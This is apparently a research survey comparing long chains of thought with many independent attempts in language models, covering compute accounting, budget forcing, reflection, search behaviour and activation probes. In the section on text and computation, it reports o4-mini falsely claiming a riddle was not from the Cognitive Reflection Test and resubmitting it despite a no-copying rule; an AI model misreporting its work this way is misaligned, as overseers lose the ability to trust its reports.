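Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and each attempt takes 2,000 tokens. Ten separate attempts with a perfect check would succeed 65% of the time, and so would a 20,000-token chain that consisted of ten independent guesses with the same check. If the chain succeeded 80% of the time, that would mean that earlier work in the chain helps later work, or that the problem needs a calculation longer than 2,000 tokens. A 50% rate would suggest that the chain repeats itself or loses track of what it has already tried.

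This comparison can't distinguish guided search from serial computation, because both give the long chain an advantage. It can also fail to detect guided search if a model learns from its failed attempts but also tends to copy them. The two effects may cancel out, making the chain look like a series of independent guesses.

### Keeping the comparison fair

A fair comparison uses the same selection rule for the long chain and the short attempts. In a long chain, the model usually selects one final answer itself. If researchers count the short attempts as a success whenever any of them is right, they give those attempts a perfect verifier that the chain doesn't have. A majority vote can understate the short attempts, because it can miss a right answer that some of them reached.

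Equal numbers of tokens also don't mean equal compute. A transformer relates each new token to all the earlier ones, an operation called attention, so tokens late in a chain take more compute than early ones. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues estimate the number of operations for N chains of T tokens each as

N · L · (c·T + d·T(T + 1)/2),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model, and c is the number of operations per token and layer that don't depend on the chain's length. For one of their models, which has 17 million parameters, a single chain of 4,096 tokens takes about 43% more operations than 16 chains of 256 tokens. At the same chain length, attention makes up a smaller share of the compute in wider models.

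### CountDown and Sudoku

Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku, so they knew exactly what each model had learned from. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 96, 11, 78 and 22 can make 16 as (96 − 78) − 22/11. There are 1,152 possible sequences of operations. The Sudoku boards were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

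For each puzzle, a searching model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including the dead ends, and a direct model learned only from the correct solutions at the end of those records. The searching model then wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model made many independent attempts. The searching model received credit if its chain reached a correct solution, and the direct model received credit if any of its attempts was correct. This rule is reasonable here because a simple program can check a solution to either puzzle.

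With equal numbers of operations, the direct model consistently did better than the searching model on CountDown and worse on Sudoku. The direct models' accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The searching models gained less and less as their chains grew, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the increasing compute that attention requires and the difficulty of keeping track of earlier states.

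The direct model's win on CountDown depends on checking its attempts. When Qin and colleagues took a majority vote among the attempts instead, the model did about as well as with a single attempt. A CountDown puzzle often has several correct solutions, so even correct attempts can give different answers and divide the vote.

The paper identifies two reasons why learning to search hurt the CountDown model. The first is that the model imitated a mediocre depth-first search, which solved only 57% of the training puzzles. The model also tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles where that search did. The direct model, trained without any search examples, solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped the searching model, but not enough to overtake the direct model.

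The other reason is that the records included every step, even those the model could have worked out without writing them down. Qin and colleagues trained another version on records that left out one intermediate step. It solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original searching model, and performed about as well as the direct model. The original model therefore lost partly because of how it learned to write down its search, and its loss doesn't show that searching is inefficient in general.

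They attribute the different result on Sudoku to the depth of the search. A CountDown solution has only three operations, so starting over loses at most two correct ones. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, so starting over after a late error can lose dozens of correct entries. Keeping correct work had the same advantage in the ten-step problem.

Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the depth of both puzzles. In a stacked version of CountDown, the first four of eight numbers have to make the fifth, and the last four then have to make the target. If each half has one solution, a search that solves the halves separately has at most 2,304 sequences to try, while an attempt at the whole puzzle has to find the one correct combination among 1.3 million. The direct model's lead shrank considerably in this version, and sometimes it did worse than the searching model. When they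 made the Sudoku search shallower by filling in ten more cells, the searching model's lead shrank for models with 38 million parameters, but the result was unclear for those with 17 million.

The searching model's lead on Sudoku may also come partly from serial computation because, unlike the direct model, it can write out intermediate steps.

### The same models after reinforcement learning

A model trained to copy search records can't easily become better than the search that produced them. In CountDown, enlarging the searching model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve it, while the direct model kept improving with size. Reinforcement learning removes this limit because it rewards the model for solving the puzzle, regardless of how it searches.

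Qin and colleagues continued training both CountDown models on the same puzzles, using the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The searching model improved at every compute budget. With 4,096 tokens it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the search it had originally copied. Its mistakes no longer followed the pattern of that search, so it had changed how it searched.

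The direct model solved just over 40% of the puzzles with a single attempt, more than any of the hand-designed searches solved with so little compute. But its attempts became so similar that extra attempts solved few additional puzzles. Most of the puzzles it now solved on the first attempt were ones it had previously solved within 64 attempts.

The results after reinforcement learning are more relevant to R1 and similar models. They suggest that this training can make a poor learned search useful while making independent attempts less varied. But the evidence comes from very small models, one puzzle and 200 test cases.

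### Forcing a chain to continue

Researchers can't retrain most released models for such a comparison, but they can force an open model to write more. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple method called budget forcing. When the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, a program removes the marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. To shorten a chain, the program inserts the marker early.

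"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested budget forcing on s1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on 1,000 chains of thought from a Google reasoning model. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. Budget forcing added the word "Wait", and the model went through the word again and found three. On the 2024 AIME, budget forcing raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. The gain levelled off after six forced continuations, and too many could send the model into a loop.

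That exam has 30 problems, so the gain is two more solved problems. When forced to continue twice, the model solved one more problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. On 500 MATH problems, continuing twice with "Wait" left accuracy unchanged at 93.0%, and continuing without an added word lowered it to 90.2%.

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that sequential compute is more effective than parallel compute, because a majority vote among 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could not match s1-32B. But s1-32B had extra training on reasoning and the Qwen model did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer chain. When they ran 16 chains of s1-32B in parallel, using a tree search guided by a process reward model, the result was better than a single longer chain, although their token count left out the reward model's compute. The single chain also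 reached the limit on how much text the model can process at once on 12 of the 30 problems when they let it use up to 512 steps.

In later tests, forcing models to write longer chains often stopped helping and then lowered accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly added "Wait" to chains from three small models in DeepSeek's R1 family. On the school problems of GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. A majority vote over independent chains totaling about 16,000 tokens, enough for about 40 chains of the original length, raised accuracy by about ten points.

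Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple model in which extra thinking only makes the answers more varied. Answers lie on a line and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The reward is a bell curve around the right answer μ_r, with variance σ_r². The average reward is then proportional to

(1/√S) · exp(−(μ_r − μ)²/(2S)), with S = σ² + σ_r².

If the model's usual answer is wrong, more variation at first puts more of its answers near the right one, but further variation scatters them too widely. The average reward is highest when S equals (μ_r − μ)². If the usual answer is right, any extra variation lowers the average reward.

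They did find that forced continuations made the final answers more varied, and they call the early gain in accuracy an illusion. The evidence for that is weak, because a model that corrects some of its errors and introduces others would also give more varied answers. Exam answers also earn no partial credit for near misses. Spreading answers at random over the thousand possible answers to an AIME problem would almost never produce the right one, so a real gain in accuracy probably needs some useful reasoning.

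Zeng and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning 40 times on each of 90 AIME problems. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and for the R1 model with 1.5 billion. Accuracy rose at first for the R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and for LIMO, another open model, then fluctuated with little further gain after about ten continuations. The models rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. For QwQ and R1, independent attempts also had a higher pass@k than successive revisions. Because pass@k counts any right answer under both methods, selection can't explain that difference.

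These forced continuations begin where the model would have stopped, so they measure what it gains by reconsidering a finished answer and provide little evidence about the reasoning that led to it. The models may also handle very long chains badly for technical reasons. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes stabilising forced chains by keeping only a changing selection of the model's earlier thoughts in its working memory.

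### Two studies with opposite results

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that successive revisions almost always beat independent attempts. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts do better. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

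| | Sharma and Chopra | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-OSS and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 | Qwen3, small R1 models, Gemini 2.5 |
| Tasks | AIME, science questions | AIME, programming |
| Limit for one attempt | 4,096 tokens | About 32,000 tokens of context; no thinking limit for Gemini |
| What the model sees in the next round | Its earlier reasoning | Its earlier solutions, with the reasoning removed or summarised |
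| What is equal on both sides | Maximum number of tokens | Number of solutions |

Sharma and Chopra compared three, six or nine independent attempts by each model with the same number of successive rounds. In each round after the first, they asked the model to review its previous reasoning for gaps or errors. With both methods, they chose the final answer by a vote among the answers. Successive rounds scored higher in 43 of 45 combinations of model, test and number of attempts (95.6%). The largest lead was for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, where successive rounds scored 76.7% and independent attempts scored 30.0%.

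The table gives the average lead of successive rounds, in percentage points, calculated from their scores. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 3 |

The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of this lead. Zeng and colleagues found that limits below 16,000 tokens significantly reduced the accuracy of the reasoning models they tested on the AIME. If a calculation takes 8,000 tokens, no independent attempt limited to 4,096 can finish it, but a model working in successive rounds can continue it in the next round. After three rounds, Qwen3-30B solved 67% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47% for nine independent attempts with three times the total token limit.

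Sharma and Chopra instead attribute the lead to error correction and accumulated context. They found that voting rules favouring later rounds did better than those favouring earlier ones. This fits their explanation, but we would also expect it if many calculations only finished in the later rounds.

Some of their scores are inconsistent. With six rounds on the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B scores 60% in the main comparison, but at most 50% under any of the seven voting rules they report separately. Their preferred rule gives more weight to answers the model wrote with greater certainty. Using the separate scores for that rule turns only two of the wins into ties, so the inconsistency doesn't explain the overall result.

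Gu and colleagues let the model finish a solution before asking it to answer again, showing it either only its latest solution or all of them. Independent attempts did better than both versions, and showing only the latest solution worked slightly better than showing all of them. On the AIME, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. They had first compared a vote among the independent attempts with only the last answer from the successive rounds. Applying the same selection rule to both sides sometimes narrowed the gap but did not close it, and a perfect selection rule could widen it. Long inputs were not the main cause either. With up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash still solved between 61% and 63% of the problems with a single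 attempt.

The main cause they identify is that models explore less once they can see earlier solutions. For every model they measured, successive solutions were more alike than independent ones. The models also reasoned less in later rounds. With up to eight solutions in the sequence, models that could see all the earlier ones wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning on average. In one AIME example, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in two successive rounds with almost the same argument, but the right answer was 735.

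When Gemini 2.5 Flash made one new attempt at a programming problem, it did better when it could see more earlier solutions. When it made several new attempts and a perfect selection rule chose among them, it did better without the earlier solutions, because seeing them made the attempts more alike, so additional ones helped less.

Successive rounds did better when Gu and colleagues showed the model the errors a failed program produced on all the tests, including the hidden ones that determined its score. With this feedback, successive rounds matched independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the R1 model with 14 billion parameters, but not for the one with 7 billion. So even with an almost ideal verifier, guided search did no better than filtering with an equally good one. A model solving a mathematics problem would not normally have such feedback.

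The independent attempts used more compute for the same number of solutions, because the models wrote much less in the later rounds. This may explain some of the gap. Extra rounds would not necessarily close it, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve with more rounds on programming problems when it could see all its earlier solutions.

The two studies are consistent if a longer chain helps until the model has room to finish its calculation, and fresh attempts help more after that. Sharma and Chopra mostly tested models below that point, and Gu and colleagues mostly tested them above it. A direct test would repeat Sharma and Chopra's experiment with the same models and a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt. If this explanation is right, the lead of successive rounds should shrink or disappear.

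Each independent attempt in Gu and colleagues' study was a full chain of thought, so their result also doesn't mean that reasoning models only guess and check. The models explored too little when returning to a finished solution, but they may still search effectively before committing to one.

### When each side wins

A long chain beats many short ones when the necessary calculation doesn't fit into a short one, as in the graph-connectivity theorems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a practical example with Google's Gemma 3 models on tasks that require executing many steps over several turns. A majority vote among direct answers, using as many tokens per turn as one chain of thought, improved accuracy slightly but fell far short of the chain of thought. This is evidence that the chain's advantage comes from serial computation, since the task requires carrying out steps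 rather than choosing among alternatives.

Long chains also do well when a solution has many steps, as long as the feedback on errors is accurate. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which revising an answer beat best-of-N when the feedback was right more than 90% of the time.

Training affects how well a model uses the extra length. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck used reinforcement learning to teach a model to control the length of its reasoning. At equal token counts, longer chains from this model were almost always better than a majority vote over independent attempts. Ghosal and colleagues found the reverse when they used "Wait" to make models continue past the point where they would have stopped. A trained model can plan its reasoning to fit the available length, while a model forced to continue has to add to an answer it has already finished. Voting still helped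 in Aggarwal and Welleck's experiments, by more than 10% in some cases, so voting and longer chains can complement each other.

Many independent attempts beat one long chain when each attempt has enough tokens to finish, when failures come from an unlucky start, and when a check or a vote can pick out the right answer. They are particularly useful for shallow problems such as CountDown, where starting over wastes little work. They help much less if the model makes the same mistake every time.

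On some questions, neither more steps nor a different approach helps. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on questions that depend mainly on factual knowledge. If the model has never learned the fact, a vote among independent guesses can't supply it either.

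## What the written reasoning shows

Researchers can compare the accuracy of chains of thought at equal compute without reading them. When a model's full chain is visible, they can also read it to check whether later attempts depend on how earlier ones went.

### After the first answer

A reasoning model often states an answer and then keeps reasoning for thousands of tokens before committing to it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this extra text contributes. They called each answer stated along the way a candidate answer, and used "reflection" only for the text between one candidate answer and the next.

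The study tested eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the easier AMC exam, Olympiad Bench, and 500 problems from MATH. Each model attempted every AIME problem 32 times, every AMC problem four times, and the others once, producing 3,427 chains of reasoning per model.

To find the candidate answers, gpt-oss-120b read each chain line by line, without having to solve the problem, and recorded every line that gave the requested quantity or left only a trivial step, such as taking a remainder. A rule-based program then marked each candidate right or wrong. Human reviewers checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%. Using a different model or a reworded prompt for the extraction put the first candidate at about the same point in the chains.

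Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first candidate | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
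| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Kang and colleagues report that reflections made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, though the averages in their table give 15% to 41%. The reflections raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

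The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first candidates are already right. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was wrong 18.8% of the time, and reflection recovered a net 3.5 points of that, or nearly a fifth. The weakest model in the table recovered less than a tenth. Averaged over the eight models, the gain was about six points on Olympiad Bench but just over half a point on the 2024 AIME.

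The models did not reflect more on problems where an error was likely. Qwen3-8B stated about seven candidate answers per chain on the MATH problems and about four on the much harder 2024 AIME. Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate. This cut tokens by 30% and average accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had added.

### Training on more reflection

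Models trained on long, reflective chains do better, which is puzzling if reflection corrects so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this with chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and contained it more than six times. They made six versions of each chain, cut after the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the model that had produced it write a final answer from each cut. That answer differed from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They then trained two ordinary language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each of the six resulting datasets, which contained 28 million tokens each.

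Training on Qwen3-8B chains with six candidate answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflection for only 0.3. With R1's chains, the gain was 3.8 points, 2.65 of them from first answers. The models were trained on many more examples of double-checking, but they improved mainly at solving a problem the first time. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer chains expose a model to several approaches to the same problem.

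They also tried to teach correction directly, by raising the share of training chains with a real correction from 0% to 100%, but the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to training on longer chains. In two open models that they could compare before and after reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

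### Filtering inside the chain, and the steps before an answer

These results count equally against late self-correction and against filtering among complete answers inside the chain. If a chain worked by guess and check, it would state several different answers, reject most of them and keep one. Its first answer would then often be wrong when its final answer was right, but this rarely happened.

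Agreement between candidate answers would be weak evidence by itself, because independent attempts also agree on easy problems. At a pass rate of 97%, two independent attempts are both right 94% of the time. But the reflections were too short to be independent attempts. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before its first candidate answer and only about 1,100 in each reflection after that.

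Counting candidate answers leaves out the text before the first one, which made up 59% to 85% of the tokens in the table. In that text, a model may try a substitution, abandon it as unproductive and go back, all without stating an answer. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, catching errors this early makes search efficient. The text before the first answer could also be serial computation.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, examined whole chains, including this early part. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph of its steps and mark the ones on branches that the model later abandoned. The share of such steps is the failed-step fraction,

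FSF = failed steps / all steps.

One study collected 16 reasoning chains per question from ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions. Among chains for the same question, those with a lower fraction of failed steps were more often right, for every model and in both subjects. Length and the amount of review predicted correctness less consistently. Choosing the chain with the lowest fraction of failed steps from a set of 64 raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by up to 10%.

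This correlation does not show that exploring dead ends is useless, because a chain that happens to begin well has few dead ends to explore, and a low fraction may only reflect that lucky start. In a more informative second experiment, Feng and colleagues deleted the abandoned branches from chains that had gone wrong, and accuracy rose substantially. The failed work had therefore affected what the model wrote next, as it would in guided search, but it had led to further errors instead of helping the model avoid them.

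The number of branches is a poor guide to the quality of a search. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converted chains into trees and found that wrong answers often came with too much branching, but also with too little. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks the state of the search step by step and checks whether the model had reached a verdict on a branch before leaving it. Leaving a branch the model has ruled out is backtracking, but *ARBOR* classes leaving an unjudged branch as a failure because it wastes the work done there. Both can begin with the same words, such as "let me try another approach", so counting that phrase does not distinguish them.

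### Counting checks, retreats and subgoals

A well-known set of counts comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on CountDown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

A classifier built on GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the models' text:

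- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking;
- setting a subgoal;
- backward chaining, or working from the target towards the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama even before training, and it verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose. To test whether the behaviours mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples that contained them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, and it did equally well when the examples displayed the behaviours but all reached wrong solutions. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30% to 35%.

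The placeholder result shows that extra tokens alone do not produce the improvement. The experiment shows that, at least on CountDown, a model must start with some of these habits for reinforcement learning to build on them. It does not measure how much any one check or backtracking step contributes to an answer after training.

The counts can also miss a search that the model continues without writing down its judgments. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", which could guide its next trial. Later it listed trials without comment until it found the solution. Without such remarks, a reader can't tell whether the model still uses each failure to choose the next trial or simply works through a list, and the number of recorded checks falls in either case.

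### How mixed difficulty distorts the counts

Researchers who pool transcripts from many problems can find a dependence between attempts where there is none. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 0.5 and half a pass rate of 0.1, and every attempt is independent. First attempts succeed 30% of the time. The failures come disproportionately from the harder half, so second attempts at the failed problems succeed only

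(0.25 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1) / 0.70 ≈ 24%

of the time, and third attempts 19%. The model has not become any worse. The problems that remain are harder.

Pooled data like these could lead someone to conclude wrongly that a failed attempt makes the next one worse, or that the model tends to repeat its answers, because an attempt is right 43% of the time after a right one and only 24% of the time after a wrong one. Pooling can also hide a real benefit. If reading the first failure raised each pass rate by a fifth, to 0.6 and 0.12, second attempts would succeed 29% of the time, which still looks like a slight decline.

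Models abandon a correct early answer more often on some problems than on others. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sampled eight fresh chains for each of 367 mathematics problems and counted those that had the right answer early on but ended with a wrong one. The counts varied between problems 2.6 times as much as they would have if this happened at the same rate on every problem.

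The same distortion affects correlations between accuracy and length or backtracking, because models write longer chains and backtrack more on harder problems. Feng and colleagues avoided it by comparing only chains for the same question. The equivalent test for repeated attempts is to compare a later attempt with a fresh one at the same problem.

### Retries against fresh attempts at the same problem

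Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, concluded that second attempts succeed mainly by chance. They asked eight models to write trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Three other model runs judged the questions. Each model then explained what was wrong with its rejected questions, wrote itself advice and tried again.

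When a second attempt failed, it had the same type of fault as the original 85% of the time, compared with 75% when the researchers randomly shuffled faults across models within each task and type of advice. But if each model tends to produce a particular type of fault, even independent attempts by the same model would repeat faults more than 75% of the time.

The models' pass rates fit the conclusion in only one of the two tasks. When the models had to invent questions, 17% of first attempts passed, and the session averages imply that about 13% of retries did. Independent attempts at problems of mixed difficulty could produce that drop. When the models had to find existing trick questions, 29% of first attempts passed and about 44% of retries did. Independent retries should do no better than first attempts, so in this task the models apparently used something from their failed attempts.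 The judges had also told them which questions had failed, which is help that a model reasoning alone doesn't have.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compared sequences of formal proof attempts with memoryless sampling on the same theorems. When a Qwen model could see its earlier proofs, 66% to 78% of its attempts were exact copies of one of them. After 64 attempts, even the version that also received the verifier's error messages had solved fewer theorems than memoryless sampling, by 12 to 25 percentage points depending on which theorem the analysis left out. With only 11 theorems per model, the size of the gap is uncertain, but memoryless sampling solved more whichever theorem was left out.

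*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar effect in small programming models. When the model started afresh, 2% to 14% of consecutive programs were nearly identical, compared with 33% to 68% when it saw its failed program. Fresh attempts were also more accurate, although their advantage shrank as the models got larger. This seems to be because larger models wrote better first programs to edit, since the feedback itself did not become more useful.

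A model can solve more tasks when it can read the records of its earlier attempts. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tested a Grok model on 46 tasks that involved designing mechanisms, such as a hinged toolbox, in computer-aided design software. The model completed 19 tasks with a single attempt at each and 24 with eight independent attempts. When it could read the records of earlier attempts, it completed 36 within eight attempts. In the independent runs, it solved seven tasks every time and failed 22 every time. Independent repetition helps little when pass rates are so close to zero or one, so the model had much more to gain from learning what had gone wrong.

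These experiments compare separate attempts run by a program. To make a similar comparison within a single chain, researchers would have to stop a model just after it abandons an approach, let it continue, and compare how often it succeeds with how often fresh chains do, given the same number of tokens. Wolf and colleagues came close to this by measuring the pass rate along a chain, but they didn't compare it with fresh chains.

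### Systematic search and wandering

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, compared reasoning models with an ideal searcher. They describe a problem as a set of states, with rules for moving between them and one or more goals. An exploration is systematic if it

- makes only moves that the rules allow;
- reaches a goal;
- includes no state that could be left out without losing a goal or a dead end.

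They argue that a solver without such discipline fails abruptly as problems grow. In their example, the solver explores a tree with d levels and two branches at every point, and m of the endpoints are solutions. A complete depth-first search always finds one. A wandering solver has as much time as it needs, but at each point it overlooks one of the two branches with some fixed probability. If q is the probability that it does not, it finds a solution with probability

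1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the solver succeeds 99% of the time at depth 10, 38% at depth 30 and 6% at depth 50, so it would look almost perfect on a benchmark of shallow problems. The real decline would probably begin at a shallower depth, because the formula assumes that solutions are lost independently, while solutions that share their first steps are lost together. A solver that detected a gap and went back to it would avoid the decline.

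To compare models with this ideal, Lu and colleagues used eight tasks with known procedures, including the Game of 24, and required the models to write their steps in a fixed format that a program could check. They found models that skipped branches, returned to the wrong point, made arithmetic errors or gave final answers that contradicted their reasoning. In the Game of 24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19. QwQ-32B alternated between two failed expressions 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

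These cases show that the failures occur, but the evidence on how much they matter comes from a single task. Six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3, had to list every distinct ordering of a group of elements, some of which were identical. All six missed a larger share as the number of orderings increased, and the smaller models declined faster. The three smallest could write at most 32,768 tokens, so they may have missed some orderings because they ran out of space. The task also differs from finding one answer, where good guidance lets a model skip most of the possibilities.

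Lu and colleagues' standard is a poor test for guided search. A solver that drops a branch early because it looks unpromising has visited states that led to neither a goal nor a dead end, which are unnecessary under the definition. An exhaustive search that never evaluates its progress can pass. The repeated expressions are stronger evidence against guidance, because a model that used its earlier failures would not try the same expression again.

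### Puzzles with several right answers

If a puzzle has several correct answers, the one a model gives may reveal the order in which it searched. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested four open models on puzzles that match five entities to five values, one each. A list of exclusions leaves two, four or six valid assignments, and the model may give any of them.

The models gave one answer far more often than the others. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent answer made up 58% to 72% of the valid responses, compared with the 26% expected from uniform choice. The other solutions were within the models' ability, because the models produced nearly all of them when added clues left only one possibility.

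Hou and Tang tried to predict the preferred answer with simple search procedures. Each procedure fills in one entity at a time, tries values in the order the puzzle lists them, backs up when none fits, and stops at the first complete solution. One version takes entities in name order. Another starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values, a common rule in programs that solve such puzzles.

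Hou and Tang fixed their predictions before running the models on 48 new puzzles. Where the two versions disagreed, 42% to 48% of the three main models' responses matched the fewest-values rule and 11% to 16% matched name order. Reversing the listed order of the values raised the share of responses giving the newly predicted answer by 42 to 49 percentage points. When they fitted a mixture of eight procedures and uniform choice to the answers, the procedures received 52% to 72% of the weight.

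The models therefore answer much as an ordered search would, but other processes could give the same results. A model that guessed whole assignments and checked them would show the same preferences if its guesses favoured the same values. The entity with the fewest possible values also appears most often in the exclusions, so a model could pick it without counting anything.

Hou and Tang then looked for signs of the search in the written reasoning. They cut chains at every tenth of their length and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that ended in the original answer grew over much of the chain, and rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first trial assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". That first trial matched the one the search procedure would make in 18 of 23 cases for OLMo, 10 of 24 for gpt-oss-20b and 13 of 24 for Qwen3-1.7B. Reasoning was also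 about 2% longer for each dead end the procedure would meet, but this increase was clear in only two of the three models.

They consider the link with length weak evidence. They also say that their analyses of the chains describe the written reasoning and do not establish how the models compute their answers.

### Whether the text matches the computation

That caveat applies to all these transcript studies. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' examples, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double every day and wrote that it was not part of the published Cognitive Reflection Test, although it is a standard item in that test. After reflecting on the failure, o4-mini gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again. It mentioned the rule against copying in its text but did not follow it.

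Written reasoning can be essential to a model's computation even if it describes that computation poorly, because the model uses the text it has already written as it continues. When Hou and Tang made their models answer without written reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. The drop shows that the models needed the space to write, whether for search or for serial computation, but not that each sentence did what it appears to do.

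Experiments that edit the text depend less on whether it honestly describes the model's reasoning. When Feng and colleagues deleted abandoned branches, the accuracy of the chains changed, so those branches had some influence, whatever reason the model gave for leaving them. However, an edit can only remove written text. Qwen may have continued to check its trials on CountDown after it stopped commenting on them, and researchers have to look for that kind of check in the model's hidden states.

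## What the internal activations show

A model can evaluate unfinished work without writing the evaluation down. At each token, every layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations or the hidden state. The model computes with these numbers, so an unwritten evaluation has to appear somewhere in them.

To look for one, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations alone, such as whether the model's current answer is right. The simplest type, a linear probe, estimates the probability as

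σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains, success with such a simple classifier is evidence that the activations hold the information in an easily accessible form.

Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model. They usually compute a direction v by taking the average hidden state in one group of cases and subtracting the average in another. They then replace the hidden state h with h + αv while the model writes, where α sets the strength, and see whether its behaviour changes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats probe results alone as suggestive and gives the most weight to interventions that hold compute fixed.

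A model's search is guided only if its internal verdict on an attempt changes what it tries next. Finding such a verdict isn't enough to establish guided search, because a model that only filters its guesses needs one too.

### Probes for correct answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied five models from DeepSeek's R1 family and QwQ-32B on mathematics problems and logic puzzles. They split each chain of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. They then used a probe to predict that mark from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece.

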